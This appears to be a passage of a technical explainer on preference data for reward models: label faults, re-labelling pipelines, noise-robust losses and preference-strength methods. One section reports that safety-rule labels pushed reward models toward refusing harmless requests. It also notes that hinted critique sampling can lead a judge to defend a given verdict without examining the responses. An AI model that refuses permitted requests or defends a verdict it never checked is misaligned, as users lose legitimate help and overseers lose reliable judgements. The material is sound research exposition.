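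The method reduces the number of labels but not the amount of generated text, because 30 models still answer every request. It makes sense when labels are the main expense, as they are with specialists like Nvidia's. Melikidze and colleagues tested it only with a language model as the judge, which makes labels cheap.

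## Why are existing preference datasets re-labelled, and does it help?

Public collections hold tens of millions of preference pairs, and their responses are often usable even when the labels are not. Replacing the labels costs less than building a new dataset. DeepSeek's developers re-labelled part of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated, before they trained DeepSeek-GRM. They cited "quality issues" but did not publish their method. Other groups have given more detail about the faults they found and how they fixed them.

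### Faults in the labels

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the responses in UltraFeedback by overall score and read those at the top. Some had the highest possible score, 10, alongside a very negative written critique. Argilla quickly found hundreds of such cases, and the same mismatch appeared in a version of the dataset prepared for Zephyr, an open chat model. If a builder uses the overall score to decide which response is "chosen", one of the worst answers can be labelled as the preferred one. Builders can easily avoid this fault by using the average of the four aspect ratings instead.

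Most doubtful labels come without a critique that would reveal the problem. To find them, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model, FsfairX, in *When Data Is the Algorithm* to score both responses in every pair of five public datasets. In four of the five, including UltraFeedback and the human-rated HelpSteer, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The rate was higher in the fifth dataset, which contains only code, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot.

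FsfairX makes mistakes too, so its disagreement with 20–30% of the labels doesn't mean that 20–30% are wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured its accuracy at 84.7% on RewardBench and 63.1% on PPE Preference in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. If it picks the better response 85% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the dataset's, 75% agreement would mean that about 14% of the labels are wrong. At 80% accuracy, the same agreement would mean that about 8% are wrong.

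A different method gives a lower figure for UltraFeedback. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look inconsistent with the rest of the data. It flagged 6% of UltraFeedback and 4% of HelpSteer, but 39% of HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, and 48% of SHP, which is based on Reddit votes. The last two figures probably overstate the errors, because Pan and colleagues work with labels for single responses, whereas these two datasets record only which of two responses people preferred. If both responses are poor, Cleanlab may flag the label of the preferred one even though the preference is valid.

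### Drop the pair, swap it or judge it again

Suppose a dataset contains the request for a note about the barking dog. The threat to call the police has an overall score of 10 and the polite note has 8, so the threat is labelled "chosen". A builder who suspects this label has three options:

| Repair | What happens to the pair | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Both notes leave the dataset | Only the cost of finding it | Losing a useful comparison |
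| Swap the labels | The polite note becomes "chosen" | Only the cost of finding it | Creating an error if the original label was right |
| Judge it afresh | A person or model reads both notes and picks one, or calls a tie | At least one new judgement | Adding the new judge's own errors and preferences |

The choice between dropping and swapping depends on how often the suspected labels are wrong. If 60% of them are wrong, swapping them all leaves 40% of those pairs wrong, which is better than leaving them alone but probably much worse than the rest of the dataset. Swapping also doesn't help if the two notes are equally good, because it replaces one arbitrary preference with the opposite one.

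Djuhera and colleagues combined their five datasets, then removed weak prompts, redundant samples and pairs whose order the reward model's scores didn't support. The result, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, yet chat models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Filtering by prompt quality alone or by reward alone was not enough. The chat models were trained directly on the pairs, without a reward model, so the result is only indirect evidence about training reward models.

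### How Skywork-Reward-V2 re-labelled 40 million pairs

The largest published effort uses all three repairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI gathered 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and used them to train scalar reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Their method has a small stage that involves people and a larger automatic stage.

The first stage starts from Skywork's earlier set of 80,000 pairs, which DeepSeek-GRM also used. For each pair, language models write a short description covering the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what a user would want from a good response, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators then check the pair and correct the description. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They may consult other models but must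 make the final decision themselves. If they can't tell which response is better, they discard the pair.

The human-checked pairs form the "gold" set, which serves as a test. Pairs labelled by language models form the "silver" set, which serves as training data. Both grow over eight rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, fetch similar pairs from the unchecked pool, and fetch more of them where the reward model did badly.
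3. Have several language models label the fetched pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model judges a pair several times, and the pipeline combines the verdicts.

The number of pairs fetched in step 2 depends on the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice. If it is 50% or less, the model got the pair wrong, and the pipeline fetches eight similar pairs. At 60% it fetches four, and at 95% only one. For example, if the reward model scored the threat above the polite note, the next round would include more pairs about tactful messages.

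Fewer than 20 annotators did the human part of the labelling, together judging 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per judgement, this would cost between $10,000 and $70,000.

The second stage covers the tens of millions of remaining pairs without any human labelling. It relies on two reward models: the best one from the first stage, and one trained only on human-checked pairs. The pipeline uses them in two filters:

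- If the best first-stage model agrees with a pair's label, the pair stays as it is. If not, language models judge it afresh, again with gold pairs as examples.
- A pair also passes if its original label agrees with the model trained on human-checked pairs and with either the language models or the best first-stage model. About 5 million pairs passed in this way without new labels.

In the end, 26 million pairs survived. For an experimental version of the reward model, Liu, Zeng and colleagues also restored pairs from the discarded 14 million with their labels swapped. To see whether the filter made the right decisions, they had people judge a random sample of kept and swapped pairs:

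| Reward model used as the filter | People agree with the kept labels | People agree with the swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on human-checked pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Both of the new models | 86% | 92% |

With the earlier Skywork model as the filter, 39% of the swaps would have been mistakes, so dropping those pairs would have been safer than swapping them. With both new models as the filter, only 8% of the swaps were mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't give the sample size, and they say they lacked the resources to check the swapped pairs more thoroughly.

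### Curation or size?

The best regular model from this work has 8 billion parameters and averages 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and the version with swapped pairs averages 88.6. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averages 73.8. On RMB, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 86.4, while DeepSeek's scalar model, which is more than three times as large and uses the same kind of loss, scored 57.9. However, 26 million pairs is far more data than most reward models get, so these scores alone don't show that the re-labelling helped.

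To separate the two effects, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on the same growing pool of pairs with different treatments. The table gives average benchmark scores from an early version of the project:

| Round | Original labels | Filtered | Filtered, plus swapped pairs | Filtered without human labels | Without human labels, plus swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
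| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

More data with the original labels barely helped, and adding another 12 million such pairs in the second stage didn't help either. The filtered sets are smaller than the originals, so size can't explain their advantage. In a separate run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the pool at the time, beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

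The last two columns are the most useful for other builders. Without human labels, language models and a reward model gained only about 3 points over eight rounds, and swapping made the result slightly worse in seven of the nine measurements. With human labels, swapping added 2 to 5 points every time. This fits the earlier arithmetic, which showed that swapping helps only if most of the suspicions are right.

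Experiments on the first round also support this. Letting language models filter the new pairs on their own raised the average score by 0.1. Giving them similar human-checked pairs as examples added another 0.9, and having people do the filtering gave a gain of 2.3.

But the benefit of human labels depended on the annotators' instructions and tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point differences between the sets of pairs before the test began. The gain was 1.1 points with the written descriptions and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search and other models. These results therefore don't show that people are better judges than models without such support.

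Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained a reward model on each of the popular public datasets, without any re-labelling. Some of the results:

| Training data | Average of seven benchmarks | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Best single collection (a mix made for the OLMo 2 chat model) | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| All the datasets combined | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
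| Code pairs from ACECODER | 65.0 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (100,000) | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| OffsetBias | 57.9 | 51.3 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | 44.8 | 41.9 |

Combining all the datasets did no better than using the best single one. UltraFeedback did well despite containing hundreds of absurd scores. The ranking is a poor guide to label quality, though, because the datasets differ greatly in size and purpose. HelpSteer2 has fewer than 10,000 pairs, and OffsetBias targets a few specific biases. The Arena votes gave the best score on PPE Preference, which also consists of Arena votes, but a poor average on the other benchmarks.

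### Re-labelling HH-RLHF by safety rules

In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) replaced the human choices in samples of HH-RLHF with scores based on written rules. They started with 400 safety rules from GPT-4 and kept the 100 that overlapped least.

Applying all 100 rules to every pair would be slow, and most would be irrelevant, so a small model picks five for each pair. Li and colleagues trained it to choose rules that are relevant to the request and on which the two responses differ most. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages, and one response explains how to install spyware while the other advises against it. A rule about privacy would separate the two responses, but a rule about insults would not, because neither contains any. Llama3-70B-Instruct then rates each response under the five rules, and the one with the higher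 average is labelled "chosen".

They trained one reward model on the new labels and another on the original human labels, then tested both on the safety part of RewardBench. That part has 490 pairs in which the right response is to refuse and 250 in which it is to answer because the request only sounds dangerous. The next table groups the four refusal tests and adds a column that weights refusing and answering equally.

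| Pairs | Labels | Should refuse | Should answer | Official safety score | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Rules | 94.6 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 93.1 |
| 1,000 | Human | 90.7 | 95.8 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| 2,000 | Rules | 95.0 | 90.4 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| 2,000 | Human | 91.1 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| 5,000 | Rules | 95.8 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| 5,000 | Human | 89.8 | 94.0 | 91.2 | 91.9 |

The rules get a higher official score than the human labels at every size. The new labels made the reward model better at preferring refusals but worse at preferring answers to harmless requests. The official score gives more weight to refusals because almost twice as many of its pairs call for a refusal as for an answer. When both kinds of pair count equally, the human labels come out slightly ahead at 1,000 and 2,000 pairs. Each result is an average of only two runs, so the small differences in the last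 column mean little.

Li and colleagues' rules seem to have moved the labels towards caution. This is a safer reading than their conclusion that the rules can improve on human annotation. All 100 rules concern safety, so they barely penalise a response for refusing unnecessarily. Adding a rule such as "answers harmless questions fully" might correct this.

The choice of rules seems to matter. In a test on 1,000 newly generated pairs, choosing five rules for each pair gave a safety score of 95.1, compared with 93.9 for using all 100 rules and 92.9 for using five fixed rules. Choosing rules for each pair again gave the lowest score on requests that should be answered.

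### How much do wrong labels cost?

Re-labelling is worthwhile only if wrong labels make reward models noticeably worse. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing some of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones, training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the corrupted data, and testing it on clean benchmarks. HelpSteer2's labels run from −3 to 3, like those of HelpSteer3.

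Of the seven values a random label can take, three favour the wrong response, three favour the right one, and one is a tie. If half the labels are random, only about 21% of the pairs are labelled in favour of the wrong response.

| Labels replaced at random | Pairs that point the wrong way | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
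| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

(The second column ignores errors already in the dataset and treats every original label as a clear preference.)

When about a fifth of the pairs had the worse response labelled as better, accuracy on RewardBench fell by almost 9 points. When a tenth were mislabelled, it fell by 4 points on RewardBench and not at all on RM-Bench. Scores on hard comparisons and reasoning fell at lower levels of label noise, while safety scores held up until half the labels were random.

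In a second experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. This did little harm even when they moved every label. The RewardBench score was 0.808 with 75% of the labels moved and 0.846 with all of them moved. Moving more labels shouldn't raise the score, so differences of 3 or 4 points between runs may be due to chance, and so may the drop in score with 25% random labels.

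Random errors are also less harmful than the systematic errors that answer checkers and model judges tend to make. In early trials, Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that reward models trained on pairs with conflicting preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as text format. They say this observation needs more study, but it suggests that the same share of wrong labels could do more damage in a real dataset than in this experiment.

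### Correcting the training instead of the labels

A builder can also leave the wrong labels in place and allow for them during training. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small set of trusted labels. Each response is labelled on its own, 1 for good and 0 for bad. A helper model is trained to estimate, for each response, the probability μ that a good response like it gets a 0 and the probability ν that a bad one gets a 1.

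The reward model then trains on an adjusted loss. Write L₁ for the ordinary loss if the label is 1, and L₀ for the loss if it is 0. The adjusted versions are:

- If the recorded label is 1: ((1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀) / (1 − μ − ν)
- If the recorded label is 0: ((1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

For a good response with μ = 0.2, ν = 0.1, L₁ = 0.2 and L₀ = 1.7, the adjusted loss is −0.23 if the recorded label is 1 and 1.91 if it is 0. The recorded label is correct 80% of the time, so the average adjusted loss is 0.8 × (−0.23) + 0.2 × 1.91 = 0.2, the same as the loss with the correct label. Any single label may still mislead the model, but the errors cancel over many responses, provided the estimates of μ and ν are right.

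The trusted labels are necessary because the error rate can't be estimated from noisy data alone. If half the rude notes in a dataset are labelled "good", the annotators may have liked them or made mistakes. The helper model therefore estimates the error rates that, once corrected for, make the noisy responses match trusted responses with similar content. It measures the match with optimal transport, a mathematical method that turns one collection of points into another with the least total movement.

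Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets. They kept 5% of the labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at a rate that differed for each response. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the noisy labels | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
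| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Their earlier method, which leaves out suspicious labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best competing method with trusted labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each response makes a large difference. This is plausible because an answer that ignores an explicit instruction is much easier to label than one that offers sympathy at the expense of practical help. The gain over the best competitor is smaller, and on another measure, average absolute error, several other methods did better than CleanRM on each dataset. Chat models trained with the corrected reward models were also safer. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 0.794 on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 0.665 after ordinary reward modelling.

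The main weakness of these tests is their artificial noise. Pan and colleagues treated the original labels as correct, but for UltraFeedback these came from the overall score, where Argilla found top marks on bad answers. The "clean" labels may therefore contain errors too. The method also doesn't yet cover preference pairs, which make up most public data. But it needs few trusted labels. In a test on UltraFeedback, the benefit of adding more levelled off at about 60% of the reserved set, or 3% of the training data.

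### Does re-labelling replace people's preferences with a model's?

Two people can disagree about a response without either being wrong. If a model re-labels millions of pairs, it resolves such disagreements in its own way, and the reward model learns one set of preferences instead of many. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) raises a similar concern about the versions of UltraFeedback that reduce its four ratings to a single choice. When helpfulness conflicts with safety, the label has to favour one of them, and reasonable people would choose differently.

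The Skywork method may not capture minority preferences, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, because annotators follow guidelines written by language models and prioritise objective, uncontroversial pairs. Their evidence that the method matches human judgement is also partly circular. Language models that saw similar gold examples agreed with the gold labels on 84% of subjective pairs, while people working without language models agreed on 76%. But the gold labels came from people who used language models and the same guidelines, which gives an advantage to methods that resemble this process.

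Many datasets, however, reflected a model's preferences from the start. GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, for example, so re-labelling it replaces one model's judgments with another's. The Skywork pipeline also puts every pair with an original human label into its first stage, and the fully automatic second stage handles only the rest.

Votes by Chatbot Arena's visitors, who had no part in the re-labelling, are a fairer test of it than the gold labels. On PPE Preference, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model picked the visitor's choice 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open model. Agreement should have fallen if re-labelling had replaced human preferences with a model's. The Skywork model also beat the language models that had helped to label its data, whose combined verdict matched the visitor's choice 75.7% of the time. Some of the Skywork model's agreement may come from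 Arena votes in the public training data, but a reward model trained on 100,000 such votes alone reached only 69.4%.

This answers only part of the objection, because a high score on Arena votes shows agreement with the typical visitor. A reward model could score well while always matching the majority's preference, and the filters encourage this by removing pairs on which the judges disagree. This is mostly an advantage for factual questions and code. The language models classified about three quarters of the Skywork pairs as objective. For the remaining quarter, dropping a disputed pair or keeping the individual votes is more honest than giving it a confident new label.

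It also helps if builders publish what they changed. Djuhera and colleagues released their five datasets with the reward scores attached, so anyone who disagrees with removing a pair can put it back. Outsiders can't reverse DeepSeek's new labels for UltraFeedback in this way.

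## What is preference strength, and what is it used for?

Preference strength records how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, which a preference pair alone does not show. It can also help us infer which response is better in pairs that nobody compared. If the polite note about the dog is much better than the threat but only slightly better than a clumsy, friendly note, the clumsy note should be better than the threat. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of inference as one reason to expect that strength will help reward models generalise.

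### Where the grades come from

The direct way to get the strength is to ask. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators graded each pair from −3 to 3, on the scale that HelpSteer3 later reused. The guidelines define the grades roughly as follows:

| Grade (either sign) | Wording | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slightly better | Minor differences in clarity or formatting, or a matter of taste |
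| 2 | Better | One response is clearly better, but the other is still acceptable |
| 3 | Much better | One response is correct and the other isn't, or only one follows the instructions |

For each pair, Nvidia averaged the three closest grades, as it later did for HelpSteer3. It dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three grades were more than 2 points apart, such as a pair with grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3. It also excluded from training the 22% of remaining pairs whose average was 0, which left 7,118 pairs.

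Before filtering, annotators agreed only moderately on which response was better and by how much, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. After filtering, it was 0.878. The filtering also seems to have helped the reward model. Keeping the pairs with widely spread grades lowered its RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and averaging all the grades instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3.

A builder who has ratings of single responses can estimate preference strength by subtracting one rating from the other. HelpSteer2 has both ratings and direct strength grades, and the difference in helpfulness ratings tracks the strength grades closely (a correlation of 0.90). But ratings from 1 to 5 are coarse, and when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A reward model trained on pairs derived from the ratings also scored slightly lower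 than one trained on the direct comparisons (92.9 against 93.7).

The difference between a model judge's two scores also indicates preference strength. Labelling produces other signals without extra work, such as how many annotators agreed and how quickly each one answered.

### Margin and scaled losses

Builders can use strength to select pairs, as DeepSeek-R1's developers did with their minimum score difference, or show it to a judge as a hint. Most research, however, has put it into the training loss. Write d for the reward model's score gap (chosen minus rejected) and m for the grade, from 1 to 3. Wang and colleagues compared three losses:

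- Regular Bradley–Terry: −log σ(d)
- Margin: −log σ(d − m), which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 models
- Scaled: −m · log σ(d), their own proposal

The next table gives the loss in four cases, with the push on the gap in brackets.

| Gap and grade | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, slightly better (m = 1) | 0.313 (0.27) | 0.693 (0.50) | 0.313 (0.27) |
| d = 1, much better (m = 3) | 0.313 (0.27) | 2.127 (0.88) | 0.940 (0.81) |
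| d = 4, much better (m = 3) | 0.018 (0.02) | 0.313 (0.27) | 0.054 (0.05) |
| d = −3, much better (m = 3) | 3.049 (0.95) | 6.002 (1.00) | 9.146 (2.86) |

The regular loss ignores the grade. The margin loss subtracts the grade from the score gap, so a gap of 1 on a "much better" pair, which has a grade of 3, is penalized as if the model had ranked the pair wrongly by 2. *APLOT* (2025) explains that the push to widen the gap fades only once the gap exceeds the margin. The scaled loss multiplies the regular loss by the grade and doesn't require a particular gap. A grade of 3 has the same effect as including the pair in the dataset three times, so the model learns most from strong preferences that it gets wrong.

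Wang and colleagues object that a high margin loss on a correctly ranked pair could lead the model away from a correct prediction. But the loss still widens the score gap in the right direction, so any harm would have to be indirect, for instance by drawing training away from pairs that the model ranks wrongly. A simpler objection is that the margin sizes are arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance of winning and a gap of 1 to 73%, but the words "much better" and "slightly better" don't imply those figures.

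In October 2024, these were the RewardBench scores:

| Starting model | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model, first trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The rating model scored 93.0 before it was trained on any pairs, so only the scaled loss improved on it. The advantage is small, and Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate and the saved version of each model partly by its RewardBench score, which makes differences of about a point hard to trust. The advantage also varied by subject. When training started from the chat model, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher than the regular one on Chat Hard but 1.9 points lower on Reasoning. When they trained chat models directly on the pairs with matching versions of the three losses, the models scored almost the same on the Arena Hard benchmark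 (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9).

Another argument for the scaled loss is that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, and this loss gives those pairs the least weight. A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) supports the premise. Ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days, and only 17 of the 29 judgements that had been "slightly better" favoured the same response again. The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs to test their models.

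### Learning what the grades mean

In March 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues proposed to learn the meaning of the grades from the data. Their model places thresholds along the line of possible score gaps, and each grade gets the stretch between two thresholds. The probability of a grade is then

P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

Suppose training has put the thresholds at 0.5, 2 and 4, and at the same distances below zero. With a gap of 1, the probabilities are:

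| Grade | Stretch of gaps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | Above 4 | 5% |
| Better | 2 to 4 | 22% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 35% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 20% |
| Any grade that favours the other response | Below −0.5 | 18% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade annotators gave, so here it is 1.04 for "slightly better" and 3.05 for "much better". Unlike the three older losses, it can also penalise a gap that is too wide. If the model gives a "slightly better" pair a gap of 6, the loss rises to 4.27, while the regular loss falls almost to zero.

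Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Their comparison included an older "soft label" loss, which turns each grade into a probability that the chosen response is really better, such as 95% for the strongest preference. The table averages the results across the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
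|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Thresholds learned separately for each direction | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Thresholds learned, same distances in both directions | 78.5 | 63.8 |

The symmetric thresholds have the best averages, but they came first in only seven of the twelve comparisons. Neither the margin loss nor the scaled loss was reliably better, so the scaled loss's lead in 2024 doesn't seem to be general. The results are also noisy, since scores in the same paper's label-noise test moved by 3 or 4 points for no apparent reason.

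The main comparison leaves out the regular loss, so it doesn't show whether the older methods beat ignoring strength altogether. A separate test on RewardBench, with one base model, compares the regular loss with symmetric thresholds. The regular model made 433 errors and the threshold model made 282. The threshold model's errors averaged 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for the regular model, but this difference may simply reflect a smaller range of scores. The regular loss always rewards wider gaps, whereas the new method limits the size of its thresholds. Dividing each error by the model's typical gap would give a fairer comparison of error size.

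The threshold model can also predict the grade. On 448 test pairs, it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one level 72.5% of the time. Always answering "tie" would score about 22% and 55%, judging by the distribution of grades in HelpSteer2-Preference. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to already trained margin, scaled and soft-label models, none of them beat the 55% within-one-level score. Those models may rank responses well, but the gaps between the scores they give two responses are a poor measure of preference strength.

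### Agreement and response time

ResponseRank (Kaufmann et al.) uses only the order of the preference strengths, not how much they differ. It sorts a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the model's score gaps to follow that order and stay above zero. Suppose a group has one strong and one weak preference. If the model gives the strong one a gap of 2 and the weak one a gap of 1, the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53. The regular Bradley–Terry loss adds up to 0.44 in both cases. A pair without a strength forms its own group, where the loss reduces to the regular one.

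One study tested several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair. A reward model trained with agreement among the four as the signal scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than one trained with the regular loss, and it matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. The annotators' own ratings of strength ("slight" or "clear") added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. These figures are averages of 30 runs, so they are more reliable than most in this area.

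This reduces the number of pairs needed, but each pair still needs several judgements, so it is most useful to a builder who collects those anyway, as Nvidia does. The experiment didn't test whether 700 pairs with four judgements each are better than 2,800 pairs with one, which would matter to someone with a fixed budget.

Response time was a poor measure of preference strength on MultiPref. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, and in simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the regular loss with 61–83% of the data. But MultiPref's annotators also had to grade several qualities and write justifications, so their response times probably didn't show how long they spent deciding. Long responses also take longer to read, and grouping the pairs by length didn't solve the problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026)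 reports better results on simulated data and on choices between payments at different times. Those options take seconds to read, so the results may not carry over to comparisons of long texts.

### A large difference or a certain one?

Preference strength can mean how certain a preference is or how large it is. Annotators may all agree that a note with a missing comma is worse than the same note without the mistake, even though the difference is tiny. They may also disagree about whether a polite note should offer to walk the dog, although each of them thinks it matters a great deal. Agreement measures certainty, while a grade of "much better" is supposed to measure size. In the loss, a margin treats the grade as a size, while a soft label treats it as a degree of certainty.

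Choices alone can't separate the two. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) show why in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each request has its own amount of noise, q:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(difference in quality / q)

A difference of 2 with q = 1 and a difference of 4 with q = 2 both give 88%. Most datasets have only one comparison per request, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases even if the margin is known.

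Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a small network on data from all requests to estimate a scale for each request from features of its text. They tested this on chat models trained directly on HelpSteer3's pairs, without a separate reward model. They then used a Skywork reward model to compare these models' answers with those of a chat model trained without preference strength. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training with fixed margins alone produced the better answer in 54.8% of 800 comparisons, where 50% means no difference. The full method, which also corrects for response length, won 65.3% of comparisons with the learned scale and 56.6% without it. Allowing for differences between requests thus seems to matter more than the margin itself, though each figure comes from one training run. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the learned scale may also reflect errors other than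 annotators' uncertainty.

Averaging the grades hides the distinction. If two annotators give −3 and two give 3, the average is 0, the same as if all four barely cared. Such conflicts are common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, even after excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Nvidia's rule removes pairs with widely spread grades, so its data has fewer of these false ties but also fewer questions that divide people.

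### People use the scale differently

One annotator may call a response "much better" where another would call it only "better". *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Annotators differed less when they compared two items.

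*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) measured how much correcting for such habits improves predictions of people's ratings. It used data from 1,394 people who had rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Raj fitted a line for each person that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating, and pulled the line towards the average when the person had given few ratings. The typical error in predicting a new rating fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting one person's scale doesn't change which response that person puts first.

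Annotators' personal habits affect how strong a preference they report far more than which response they prefer. A margin or scaled loss carries these habits into training, so an annotator who tends to give extreme grades can have up to three times the influence of a cautious one. ResponseRank avoids this by comparing reported strengths only within one annotator's work. This requires a record of who gave each grade, which many public datasets lack.

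### Strength for pairs from a checker

A right–wrong pair from an answer checker has no natural strength. In the coin problem, the checker marks both 3/8, which misses one sequence of heads and tails, and 1,200 as wrong. Under Nvidia's guidelines, a correct response would be "much better" than either, so a builder could give every such pair a strength of 3. With the scaled loss, each mathematics pair, including any the checker mislabeled, would then count three times as much as a slight preference between two notes. If the checker marks one of two correct responses wrong and the model scores them equally, the push from the false label rises from 0.50 to 1.50. Leaving these pairs at a weight of 1 is safer unless the checker is very accurate.

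Some checkers do give partial credit. The share of unit tests that a program passes is one example. Another comes from tool use, where a model has to call a function with the right inputs. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) built training data of this kind for their generative reward model ToolRM in *One Model to Critique Them All*. A rule compares each call with a reference and gives a score from 0 to 1 for the share of inputs that match. Suppose the task is to book a restaurant table, with four inputs:

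| Response | Correct inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Restaurant, date, time and number of guests | 1.00 |
| B | Restaurant, time and number of guests | 0.75 |
| C | Restaurant | 0.25 |

The strength of a pair is the difference between its scores, so it is 0.25 for A and B and 0.50 for B and C. This difference is based on a count of inputs, not on the consequences of errors. Response B books the wrong day, which may make it as useless to the customer as response C, but the preference for B over C is still stronger than the preference for A over B.

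ToolRM uses strength only to choose the training data. During training, the model gets the same reward for a correct choice whatever the strength. Li and colleagues selected 30,000 pairs, balancing weak and strong preferences and the seven source datasets as evenly as possible. They also favoured tasks with more calls and inputs. Selecting pairs at random instead lowered accuracy on their tool-use benchmark from 71.9% to 67.2%. But random selection also changed the balance of datasets and made the tasks simpler on average, so the drop can't be attributed to the range of strengths.

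ACECODER does the opposite and leaves out pairs of programs with similar pass rates. Both choices can be reasonable, because a failed test may itself be faulty, whereas a single wrong input in a function call is usually a real mistake. ToolRM's weak pairs are therefore more likely to be labelled correctly.

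## What happens when the judge is shown the answer first?

Generative reward models have to learn to write critiques, usually from examples. Preference datasets rarely contain critiques, because they record which response is better but not why. DeepSeek-GRM's fine-tuning stage used 186,000 critiques, far too many for people to write, so developers have a capable language model write them and use the preference labels to decide which ones to keep.

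Sampling critiques and keeping those that reach the correct verdict works poorly on hard items. If the model reaches the correct verdict once in ten attempts, three attempts produce no usable critique 73% of the time, and the items it fails are often the most instructive. One solution, called hinted sampling, is to put the correct verdict in the prompt and ask for a critique that leads to it. The model may then defend the verdict without examining the responses.

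### Sampling with and without a hint

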